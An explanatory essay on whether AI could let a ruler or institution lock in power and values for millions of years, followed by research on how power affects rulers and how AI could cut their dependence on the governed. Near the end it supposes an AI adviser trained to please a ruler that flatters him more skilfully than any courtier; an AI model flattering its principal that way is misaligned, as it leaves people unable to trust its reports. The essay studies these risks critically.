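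Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop AI transparent enough for this, and more likely than not that it could practically eliminate internal drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. The rest of the argument depends on this step, and their confidence in it is modest.

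Developers in 2026 can already reload an old model exactly as it was, but the rest of this proposal is untested. No general-purpose AI has run an institution for even ten years, and nobody knows how faithfully a reloaded model would judge a world that had changed radically since it was saved.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Several copies can also vote, which works very well against random errors. Suppose each copy gets a question wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the majority is wrong about 0.001% of the time. With eleven, it is wrong about once in two billion votes, so a regime that held one such vote a year would probably not get a wrong answer in a million years.

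This only works if the errors are independent. Copies of the same AI have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so a question that misleads one copy may mislead them all. If the copies always make the same mistakes, a thousand of them will be wrong 1% of the time, as often as one. The last column of the table shows a milder case, in which one question in a thousand misleads every copy and other errors are independent.

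| Copies voting | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if one question in 1,000 fools every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 11 | About 1 in 2 billion | 0.10% |

In the milder case, adding copies beyond the fifth hardly helps. If the copies voted once a year, they would give about a thousand wrong answers in a million years, nearly all of them unanimous. The regime would have no warning, because it would also expect a unanimous vote when its copies were right.

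A commenter on *AGI and Lock-in* describes how such a mistake could change an institution's aims without anyone noticing. In the commenter's example, a civilisation is devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems miss the error because they share a flaw in reasoning, so they approve the design. From then on they devote their resources to something other than pleasure, while believing that they have kept to the original goal. Locking in one specific design would avoid this error, but that design might have been a poor one to begin with.

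A reply in the same discussion proposes reviewing arguments under many different conditions, which would catch some of these flaws. Using AI systems with different designs and training might catch more, though each new design would bring its own risk of misalignment. An institution could also forbid its AI systems to do any philosophy, or even halt technological progress, so that fewer unfamiliar arguments arose. The commenter doubts that anyone could separate philosophy from technological progress so neatly, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. A ban might also sacrifice much of the future's potential value. If the only way to achieve lock-in gave up 99% of that value, the loss would matter more than whether lock-in was feasible.

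A tyrant might not mind stagnation. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses the most confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth because a society could achieve it by stagnating completely. Shared flaws are a bigger problem for rulers who want their values to guide a growing civilisation than for those who only want to keep ruling.

### Defending a dominant regime

Once AI does all the essential work, people can't bring down the regime by refusing to cooperate and would have to attack it. In the extreme case, the regime could assign one loyal AI to watch each person all the time. *AGI and Lock-in* puts the 2022 price of renting chips with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain at about $10 an hour. For eight billion people, that comes to about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the whole world then produced. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of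 between 6 and 300 each decade. At those rates, the yearly cost after ten years would be somewhere between a little over $2 trillion and more than the world's entire 2022 output.

A regime with an AI army and police force probably wouldn't need to watch everyone closely. It would have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it everywhere at once, and from leaving for parts of space that it didn't control. It might also have to suppress ideas that could corrupt its AI systems, but the population's beliefs would no longer endanger it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that governments already use AI for video surveillance and that researchers are testing it for lie detection. No one has yet demonstrated an army or police force that needs no people at all.

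More capable AI systems outside the regime's control would be harder to monitor, since the regime's loyal AI might not understand what they were doing. The regime would have to keep its own AI at the frontier or ban anything better. Finnveden and his co-authors are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A single hack might do far more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one, and because copies of an AI share flaws, an attack that defeats one copy could defeat them all.

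Natural disasters are less of a threat. Ord estimated that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a million years, so a permanent regime would have to be tougher than humanity is now. It probably would be, because machines don't catch diseases, and large asteroids and volcanic eruptions kill mostly by blocking sunlight with dust, which would matter little to a civilisation running on nuclear power.

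*AGI and Lock-in* also treats the claim that a dominant institution could defend itself as a solid part of the argument. That seems right, apart from the worry about hacking, but assuming dominance from the start removes much of the difficulty.

### Immortal rulers and designed subjects

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adds several ways for people alive today to keep control of the future. The simplest is to live indefinitely. An end to ageing might not, on its own, add much to the average dictator's time in power, but it would matter far more to a ruler whom AI had already protected from coups and invasions. Rulers who expected to be alive in the year 3000 would also have a selfish reason to care about it, in addition to any ideological or family reasons.

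Rulers who die could still design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose the preferences of their biological children too. Until now, each generation has partly rejected the views of the one before. Some people think scientific progress depends on new people who come to old questions fresh. If moral progress does too, parents could stop it, even in a democracy, just by designing their children to hold the respectable opinions of the day.

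Designing subjects to approve of the regime could replace much of the surveillance described above. A police state watches people to find out who would rebel if they had the chance, and it would have no potential rebels to find if every subject had been designed to approve of it.

MacAskill's condition requires the ruler to know "for certain" that the subjects will never rebel. If the design failed in one person in a million, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 potential rebels. Designed people would also keep learning, and might drift for the same reasons a designed AI might. A cautious ruler would probably keep some surveillance in place for a long time, at least until a few generations had turned out as intended.

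Rulers could also redesign themselves. Besides the zealot with unshakeable faith, MacAskill imagines a person who chooses to want to obey a particular religious teacher, and also chooses to want to keep that preference. Because of the second choice, the person is unlikely ever to undo the first. Self-modification could therefore stop a ruler's own values from drifting, which none of the safeguards on AI systems would do.

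### Competition between powers

Before *AGI and Lock-in* was published, Karnofsky wrote about lock-in for Cold Takes and called it a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He described his earlier treatment as "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it. He thought technology could deal with ageing, generational change, natural disasters and the limits on what governments can monitor. He was much less sure it could deal with competition between societies, since a government with complete control of its own people could still lose a war.

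*AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the technical detail that Karnofsky lacked, but it assumes a dominant institution, so it does little to settle this doubt. In the forum discussion, someone defending the argument agrees that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, and claims only a "non-trivial probability" that one institution will dominate.

Karnofsky suggests that automating scientific research a few months before anyone else could give a lead equivalent to several centuries of ordinary progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple model of how a lead can grow. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with twice its rival's economy stays twice as large if both grow at the same rate. If growth speeds up, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead, the leader's economy is e^(2t+1) times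 as large as its rival's. That is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2, so the gap widens even though both countries follow the same path. The model shows how a small lead could become decisive, but it leaves out spying, copying, trade and war, any of which could close the gap.

Competition might also stop without a winner. Rival powers could divide the available territory and build AI systems to enforce the treaty, or defence could become much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that whole star systems would be easier to defend than to conquer. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that includes his essay, gives several reasons. An attacker would have to cross light years in view of the defender, and would know only where targets had been years earlier. Dust around the star could destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light.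 Defenders could threaten to ruin whatever the attacker hoped to gain. Each ruler might then keep their region indefinitely.

History gives some reason for doubt, since new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. MacAskill also points out that secure borders wouldn't amount to lock-in by themselves, because ideas could still cross them. A ruler safe from invasion could still have a change of mind, or be challenged by subjects who heard how people lived elsewhere.

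If competition continued forever, the outcome might still be predictable. Karnofsky considers a future in which the beings who work hardest and fight most aggressively populate most of the galaxy and do little except compete for resources. Rulers would come and go, but any who devoted too many resources to their subjects' happiness would lose to others who didn't. He also describes a third possibility, a world that deliberately preserves freedom and variety by preventing both permanent governments and unrestrained competition. He is far from confident about any of this, but he thinks most of his case for this century's importance would hold without lock-in.

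### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need all these techniques at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those years to make themselves secure for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

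Here the yearly risk of losing power keeps falling, so the constant yearly risks used earlier for past regimes don't apply. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, 10% in the next twenty, 10% in the next forty, and so on. After 17 of these periods, or about 1.3 million years, the regime would have a 0.9¹⁷, or 17%, chance of having survived. It would still eventually fall, because the chance of surviving repeated 10% risks shrinks towards zero. If the risk also halved from one period to the next, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

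In Forethought's general rule, *h*(*t*) is the risk of falling at time *t*, and the chance of surviving beyond *t* is e to the power of minus the total risk up to *t*. A regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if that total stays finite, which requires the risk to fall faster than 1/*t*. The regime with a 10% risk in each doubled period narrowly fails this condition, because its yearly risk falls roughly as 1/*t*.

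Any risk that the regime can't reduce, however small, would also keep it from lasting forever. Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), expects even a power that dominated the Earth to face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so that "forever just isn't at issue". *AGI and Lock-in* likewise names aliens as the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise locked-in regime. But whether the regime lasted a billion years or forever would make no practical difference to anyone living under it.

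### From feasible to likely

Some rulers have wanted permanence. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace Egypt's gods with a single one and gave his monuments names meaning that they would last for ever. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments. Future leaders might want stability for their own safety. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if AI makes wars and upheavals come much faster, leaders might have to make society far more stable than it is now just to live out their own lives. Making it more stable still might then take little extra effort.

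Lock-in may also become more likely over time, because a society that avoids it this century can still fall into it in the next, and may then never get out. If the yearly chance of lock-in stayed above some fixed level greater than zero, it would eventually happen. This argument doesn't establish which features of the society would be locked in, or whether they would be good.

In the comments on MacAskill's post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a reader offers a version of the argument that needs no special technology. The reader argues that changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in values and institutions, and that these changes will slow greatly after an enormous burst of growth, so values and institutions should settle down too. This is plausible, but Christianity spread through the Roman Empire without modern economic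 growth, so values could still change after growth slows.

Other sceptics doubt that any group can keep its values and stay united for so long. Organisations decay, factions form, and cultural change pushes people away from their founders' aims even when nobody intends it. Resets and error correction are a reasonable answer if the group consists of AI systems, but they don't help a ruling family or committee of humans, whose members could still quarrel over what to tell the machines. Such a group might ask an AI to enforce a bargain among its members, but they would first have to agree on the terms.

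MacAskill thinks that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. This could mean that some things are certain to be settled, or that there is a smaller chance that everything will be. Suppose the future's value depended on three separate coin tosses with equal stakes. The expected variance would fall by a third if exactly one toss were certain to take place this century, or if there were a one in three chance that all three would and a two in three chance that none would.

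He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. These include dictatorship, but also good institutions and the division of space, so he is not forecasting permanent rulers in a third of futures. The estimate is also a personal judgement that depends heavily on AI causing a burst of technological progress. In his post, he gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years. Hanson has long doubted that one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. If Hanson is right, a permanent ruler is much less likely.

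## Does holding power change a person's values?

Powerful people often seem different from everyone else, but it is hard to show that power changed their values. They may have been different before they gained power. Or they may want much the same things as before, but the people around them have stopped telling them the truth.

If a ruler can never be removed, it matters a great deal which explanation is right. If ruthless people are more likely to reach the top, a society that chose its ruler carefully could avoid much of the danger. If power changes people, choosing a decent ruler would protect the governed only for a while. If the main problem is that rulers get bad information, a ruler could do terrible harm while meaning well.

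### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing officials with ordinary citizens can't show whether power changes people's values, because a corrupt official may have become corrupt in office or sought office in order to be corrupt. Researchers learn more by studying people before they gain power, by giving power to people at random, or by correcting what powerful people believe.

| Explanation | People likely to gain power later | People who receive power at random | Powerful people who receive accurate information |
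|---|---|---|---|
| They were already different | Already differ from others | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Power changed them | Resemble others | Come to want different things | Still want different things |
| Others stopped telling them the truth | Resemble others | Want the same things but make worse decisions | Make better decisions |

All three could be true of the same ruler. *Interpersonal Power*, a research review by Sturm and Antonakis (2013), notes that power may profoundly change people but also frees them to express what they already were. A man who turns cruel in office may have wanted to be cruel for years and lacked the chance. Only a change in what he wants counts as value drift, though his subjects would suffer either way.

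### The approach and inhibition theory

In 2003, the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published the most influential account of what power does to people. They define power as the capacity to affect others by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. Their theory builds on the idea that people have one psychological system for pursuing rewards (approach) and another for avoiding threats (inhibition).

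Powerful people have many rewards within reach and few people who can punish them, so they focus more on pursuing rewards than on avoiding threats. They feel good, notice opportunities, judge quickly by rules of thumb and act on impulse. People without power have more to fear, so they watch others closely, think more carefully and hold back. According to Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, a summary of the theory, powerful people, for example, interrupt and tease more, take second helpings more readily and eat more messily.

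The theory also predicts that powerful people will be more likely to treat others as means to their own ends. But it predicts that power will make people act more in line with their existing traits, so a kind person and a cruel one should respond differently. It predicts weaker effects where powerful people must answer for their actions or could lose their position. A ruler whom nobody could remove would face neither restraint, so if the theory is right, the effects should be strongest for such a ruler.

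Even then, most of the predictions concern mood, attention and self-control. A ruler who becomes impulsive and careless hasn't necessarily acquired new aims.

### Can powerful people see another point of view?

In 2006 Adam Galinsky and three co-authors reported experiments suggesting that power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective. In the best known, 57 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each then drew a capital E on their own forehead. About a third of the high-power group drew it so that it read correctly from their own side and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the low-power group.

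In another of the experiments, 42 students did the same writing task and then read a story about a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague emails the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students in the high-power group were more likely to assume that the friend would see the sarcasm. On average, they rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend at 3.74, compared with 4.84 in the low-power group. In a further experiment, students who had recalled having power were less accurate at reading emotions in photographs of faces.

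These findings have not held up well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a register of replications, records one failed attempt to replicate the research, in 2016. It used the restaurant story with 2,969 people, about seventy times as many as the original. The average ratings were practically the same, at 3.75 and 3.80.

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and online. Only their online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 means no effect.

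The psychologist Joris Lammers, with Galinsky and other co-authors, offers one explanation for such failures. They find that recalling a time of power affects people more when the memory comes easily, and ease of recall may vary between groups. The theory might therefore still hold for real rulers, who need no reminding that they have power, but the original experiments can't show how a real ruler would respond.

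Another weakness of the writing task is that participants may work out what the researchers expect and act accordingly, a concern Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) raise in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*. A student who has just written about being in charge can probably guess how a powerful person is supposed to behave.

### Real power over real money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave Swiss business students control over other students' pay instead of assigning them a writing task. The students played a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the others must accept the result.

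The first study had 478 participants and randomly chose 162 of them as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about people in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 by making the follower lose 60. Some leaders had three followers, and some had an extra option that gained them 150 points and made their followers lose 180 in total. The researchers counted more followers and more options as more power.

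| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| **One follower** | 39% chose a selfish option | 59% |
| **Three followers** | 61% | 78% |

These are predicted probabilities from the researchers' statistical model. The researchers counted a choice as selfish if it enriched the leader but made the group as a whole poorer.

In the second study, 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each. Beforehand, everyone said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. All the leaders began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, the researchers gave 72 of them two more followers, and after another five, a fourth option. Among leaders who had earlier rejected the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never used it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19% of those with more power.

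Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty behaved better at the start, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of gaining power. The effect was more than twice as strong among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low. If the same were true of governments, choosing honest rulers would help at first but less over time.

But the rules changed along with the leaders' power. When a leader had three followers, the basic selfish option took only 20 points from each of them instead of 60. The extra option tripled the money on offer. Someone whose values never changed might refuse to take 60 points from one person but take 20 from each of three, or might resist a small temptation and give in to a larger one. In the second study, selfish choices rose most when the researchers added the extra option. The experiment is good evidence that people with more power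 may behave worse by their own stated standards, but it doesn't show that they had come to want different things.

Mead et al. (2018) came closer to measuring a change in the person by testing whether gaining power makes people more narcissistic. They found a rise in feelings of entitlement and willingness to exploit others, mainly among people who already had high testosterone. This looks like a small shift in attitude, but a questionnaire filled in soon after gaining power can't show whether the shift lasts.

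### What larger collections of studies find

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support the general theory more strongly than the replications support the perspective-taking experiments. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) covers 813 samples and 269,534 participants, and concludes that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive feelings and less restrained behaviour. It was linked more strongly to approach than to inhibition, and feelings explained more of the change in behaviour than thinking did.

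Tyler Sabey, who led an analysis combining studies of power, compares power to caffeine in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), because it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". People with power are more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive, take risks or harass someone sexually. On this view, power mostly reveals what people are already like. However, combining studies can't remove a flaw that many of them share. If some of the data come from people who already held power, part of the pattern may be due to the kind of people who gain power, rather than the effect of having it.

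Feeling powerful and holding a powerful position may also have different effects. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 245 samples and found that people's sense of power predicted their behaviour better than their actual position did. Holding a powerful position made people less inhibited by making them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more cautious. A ruler might therefore be bolder or more careful than his subjects, depending on how secure he felt.

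*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people whom researchers had made to feel powerful or powerless for a short time. On average, feeling powerful had almost no effect on helping, giving or cooperating, and the difference was not statistically significant. The powerful were much more generous when others could see what they did, and tended to be less generous when nobody could, though the second difference could have been due to chance.

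That contrast would be worrying if it held for rulers, because it would suggest that some of their generosity is for show. But only 23 of the 106 results clearly fell into one group or the other, and some entries in Zhu and colleagues' table of studies have effects outside their own confidence intervals. Findings on compassion also conflict. The psychologist Annika Scholl cites one study in which powerful people were less compassionate and another in which they were more sensitive to others' feelings, and argues that researchers shouldn't assume power affects everyone the same way.

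Some of the disagreement may come from treating power over others and independence from others as the same thing. A 2009 study by Lammers and two co-authors found that people who thought about having power over others relied less on stereotypes, while those who thought about not depending on anyone relied on them more. A later replication found weaker results for stereotyping, but in *Social and Personal Power* the original researchers argue that it still supports the distinction. *Actor and partner power are distinct and have differential effects* finds that people pay more attention to a partner's needs when the partner has more power, both in close relationships and between workers and their managers. A ruler who no longer needed anyone might therefore stop paying attention to people's needs even if his own power did not corrupt him.

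### Are ruthless people more likely to gain power?

Narcissists are slightly more likely than other people to become leaders. Emily Grijalva and colleagues combined earlier studies in 2015 and found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and emerging as a leader, which they attributed mostly to narcissists being outgoing. Karen Landay and colleagues did the same for psychopathy in 2019 and found a correlation of about 0.07. Neither trait made people noticeably better at leading.

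Weak correlations can still matter at the extremes. Suppose narcissism and success in becoming a leader both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.16. Someone with one-in-a-million success is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in success, so their expected narcissism is 0.16 × 4.75, or 0.76 standard deviations above average, which is higher than that of about 78% of people. The same calculation for psychopathy gives 63%. On these numbers, the average person at the very top would be somewhat worse than a random citizen but far from monstrous. A violent struggle for power might select for ruthlessness much more strongly than the ordinary workplaces and student groups where these correlations were measured.

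Evidence about politicians is mixed. In 2013 Ashley Watts and colleagues used experts' personality ratings of 42 American presidents and concluded that presidents were more grandiose than the general population. But the experts knew what the presidents had done in office, which may have influenced their ratings. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used Swedish records, including military tests of young men, and found in 2017 that politicians were on average more intelligent and better suited to leadership than the people they represented. The politicians also came from a wide range of social backgrounds.

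Who wants power depends on what they expect to do with it. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked Indian students to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for higher reported scores. Students who reported suspiciously high scores were more likely to want government jobs. When Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar study in Denmark, where corruption is rare, the more honest students were more drawn to public service. Both studies tested students before they had any power, so power couldn't have caused the differences in honesty.

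Keltner and co-authors (2008) argue that groups tend to give power to those who advance the group's interests, which should keep out some of the worst candidates. That protection would be missing if obedient machines let someone seize power without a group's approval.

### How different are elites' preferences?

In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Raymond Fisman and colleagues compared about 200 Yale Law School students, a group likely to have power later, with about 1,000 Americans from a broad national panel. Each participant repeatedly divided money with an anonymous person. Sometimes giving up a dollar gave the other person much more than a dollar, and sometimes much less.

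This let the researchers separate how selfish a person is from how much they value equality. In their model, a participant who keeps *x* and gives the other person *y* tries to maximize [α*x*^ρ + (1 − α)*y*^ρ]^(1/ρ). A higher α means they care more about themselves. If ρ is above zero, they care more about the total amount of money, so they spend less on giving when it becomes more expensive. If ρ is below zero, they care more about equality, so they spend more on giving when it becomes more expensive, to keep the other person from falling too far behind.

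The law students were more selfish than the wider public and much less concerned with equality. About four in five favoured efficiency (a larger total), compared with about half of the public. Students whose choices in the game showed more concern for equality were also more likely to go on to work for non-profit organisations.

Most of these students had not yet held serious power, so the gap must have come from selection, upbringing or education. Ordinary politics can also accommodate this gap. Half of the public shared the students' preference for efficiency, and few people would call it alien to want a larger total, even if it is shared less equally. A ruler with this preference might tolerate more poverty than his subjects would like, but he would still give their welfare some weight.

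Later work suggests that rich people's views on inequality vary with how they became rich. Alain Cohn and colleagues found that Americans in the top 5% by income or wealth accepted more inequality than other Americans. The difference was concentrated among those who had risen into that group, while people born rich were more like everyone else. That doesn't fit the idea that simply being rich makes people indifferent to inequality. Those who rose may have accepted more inequality from the start, or may have come to think they earned their success.

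In a study published in 2019, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed American technology entrepreneurs, whose political influence was growing. The entrepreneurs supported higher taxes on the rich but opposed much regulation of business, an unusual combination among wealthy Americans. The researchers found evidence that distinctive underlying values explained part of the pattern, so becoming powerful in one industry doesn't simply give people the usual views of the rich.

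Wealthy people aren't reliably less honest, either. In a Dutch field experiment published in 2021, James Andreoni and colleagues had envelopes containing money delivered to the wrong addresses. Rich households returned them more often than poor ones. The researchers thought that the poor households' greater need for money explained much of the difference. A poor person who becomes rich might therefore behave better without becoming kinder. More power might likewise make a student behave worse without making them crueller.

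### Flattery and preference falsification

A ruler can become estranged from his people even if his aims stay the same. If he wants them to be prosperous and content, and everyone who reports to him says they are, he will see no reason to change policies that are ruining them. When somebody complains, he may conclude that the complainer is lying or working for an enemy.

Fear can lead officials to give a ruler false reports. According to a 2006 study for the American military, which drew on interviews with captured Iraqi officials, Saddam Hussein asked his ministers for frank advice in 1982, during the war with Iran. The health minister suggested that he step down temporarily, and Saddam had him killed, which gave later advisers good reason to be less frank.

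People may flatter a superior even when they have little fear of him. In a model that the economist Canice Prendergast published in 1993, a manager can't observe the truth directly, so he judges an employee's report partly by whether it agrees with what he already believes. This gives the employee a reason to guess the manager's opinion and report something close to it. The manager then becomes more confident in his opinion because he hears it repeated. The more he rewards people for being right, the more reason they have to do this, because he judges who is right partly by his own opinion.

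The public can mislead a ruler too. The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. In a 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, he imagines ten people who all dislike their government to different degrees. Each will protest openly only if a certain share of the others already does. The required shares are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%.

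The first of the ten people protests whatever happens, so 10% of the population is protesting. Everyone else will join only if more than 10% already are, so the protest stops there. If the second person becomes slightly angrier and will join at 10%, the opposition grows to 20%. That is enough for the third person, who brings it to 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. The population's private feelings have barely changed, and just before the revolution the ruler would still have seen only one protester.

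The public may be as badly informed as the ruler. East Germans knew their own opinions before the revolution, but not how many others shared them. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Elected politicians make related mistakes, even with free newspapers and opinion polls. Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that American state legislators of both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than they were. In a field experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson, New Mexico legislators who received the results of a survey of their own district were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But these legislators wanted to be re-elected, so the result doesn't show what a ruler would do with the same survey if his people had no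 power over him.

A ruler might use AI to learn people's opinions from their private messages and behaviour. But people who knew about this might hide their opinions in private too, and an AI adviser trained to please him could flatter him more skilfully than any courtier. Even perfect information would help the governed only if the ruler still cared what they wanted. False information can also change his values over time. A ruler who believes for years that his critics are traitors may come to hate them, and he could keep hating them even after learning that he was wrong.

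### From an hour in a laboratory to decades of rule

Power in these experiments is small, brief and reversible. A student controls a few dollars for about an hour, whereas a ruler may hold office for thirty years. Many participants were also students in their early twenties who had never tried to gain power, while most dictators have fought hard for it.

It isn't clear whether the effects would grow or fade over a longer period. Each selfish decision could make the next one easier, and a ruler surrounded by people who depended on him might gradually forget what it was like to need anyone. But people get used to pleasant circumstances, so the excitement of having power could wear off. Even a small yearly change could become large over a century if it always went in the same direction, but no laboratory study has lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

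Daniel Enemark and colleagues (2016) recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election. Luck largely decides close elections, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand. In games played for money, the winners were more likely to return a favour. This is some of the best evidence that holding office changes how people behave, and the change wasn't towards simple selfishness. But returning favours can sustain corrupt deals as well as honest cooperation, and these local politicians still needed other people's support.

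The evidence on national leaders covers longer periods but is much weaker. The late turn to repression among long-serving autocrats, mentioned earlier, could reflect a change in values, growing fear, illness or years of bad advice. In 2009 David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that some leaders acquire a "hubris syndrome" in office. Its signs include contempt for advice, recklessness and a belief that only history or God can judge them. Owen and Davidson looked for it in a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, using biographies and other records. They already knew how each leader's career had turned out, and they had no comparable group of people who never gained power. They thought the syndrome usually fades after a leader leaves office, which a permanent ruler would never do.

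## What ties rulers to the people they govern, and what if AI cuts the tie?

A ruler can act on his values only as far as the people he depends on will let him. A king who despises his soldiers still has to feed them. If he lives on taxes, he has a reason to keep the taxpayers healthy and at work, even if he cares nothing for them. This dependence can make rulers with very different values govern in similar ways. AI could end it by providing the work, revenue and force that rulers now get from people.

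### Why some rulers build roads and others buy generals

Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with three colleagues, explains how a ruler's policies depend on the number of people he has to please. Those people are his winning coalition, and they come from the selectorate, which is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. In a democracy the coalition may be about half of the voters, while a dictator may need only a few generals and party bosses.

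A leader can reward supporters with public goods, such as safe streets, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, such as cash and monopolies, which benefit only the people who receive them. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) models the cost of these rewards as *pg* + *Wz*, where *g* is the number of units of public goods, *p* is the price of each unit, *W* is the number of supporters, and *z* is the number of units of private goods each supporter receives. Each extra supporter raises the total cost of private goods but not of public goods. A supporter's benefit in the model is √*g* + √*z*, so each additional unit of either is worth a little less than the one before.

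When the budget is fixed, supporters like it best when *W*/(*W* + *p*) of it goes to public goods. Suppose the budget is 1,000,000 and *p* is 1,000.

| Supporters the leader needs | Share of budget for public goods | Units of public goods | Private goods for each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10 | 99,010 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 990 | 0.1 |

All three leaders want to stay in office and control as much money as possible. The one with ten supporters isn't crueller than the others, but bribing ten people is a better use of the budget than bribing 100,000.

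The table shows the best offer a challenger could make. The incumbent can offer less and still keep his supporters, because a challenger who takes office may drop the people who helped him for others he prefers. If the selectorate has 200,000 members, a supporter's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is 1 in 20,000 when the coalition has ten members and 1 in 2 when it has 100,000. If supporters also value each period's rewards half as much as those of the period before, a leader with ten supporters can keep about 75% of the budget for himself, while a leader with 100,000 can keep about 1%. A ruler with strange or cruel aims would pay for them out of this surplus.

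Rulers can exploit supporters' fear of exclusion. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe a meeting at which Saddam Hussein read out the names of 68 alleged plotters one by one, and guards removed those who were reluctant to leave. He later had 22 of them executed. The plot was probably invented, but the men who remained in the room cheered him because they had kept their places in a smaller coalition.

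If obedient machines replaced most of a ruler's supporters, *W* would fall towards zero, and so would the share of the budget spent on public goods. He might still need a few engineers for a while. The theory can largely ignore a ruler's values as long as he has supporters to satisfy. But a ruler who needed nobody could keep the whole budget, and his values would then determine how everyone else lived.

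Consistent with the theory, democratic leaders last about half as long in office as autocrats, and people in democracies live about 14 years longer, but democracies also tend to be richer. The usual measure of coalition size is built largely from parts of a democracy index, including whether a country's leader is chosen competitively, so it is hard to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of other features of democracy. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticised some of the original tests. In a reply summarised by ScienceGate, the theory's authors accepted the criticism of their handling of other variables but maintained that coalition size predicts what governments provide.

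*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) finds that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, and the larger the share of rewards they give as private goods. It also finds that coalition size matters more than time in office. Under a permanent ruler with no coalition, both factors would push public goods and freedoms down.

### What oil money does to governments

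Oil offers a partial test of the idea that governments are responsive because they need the public. A government can sell oil without educating its people or winning their cooperation. Political scientists call countries that live on this sort of income "rentier states." If the idea is right, oil should make governments less responsive. Crops should reduce responsiveness less, since growing them takes many more workers.

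*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found this pattern in data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. A country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. The drop was largest in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people with no previous oil exports, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower its score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but only by 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect.

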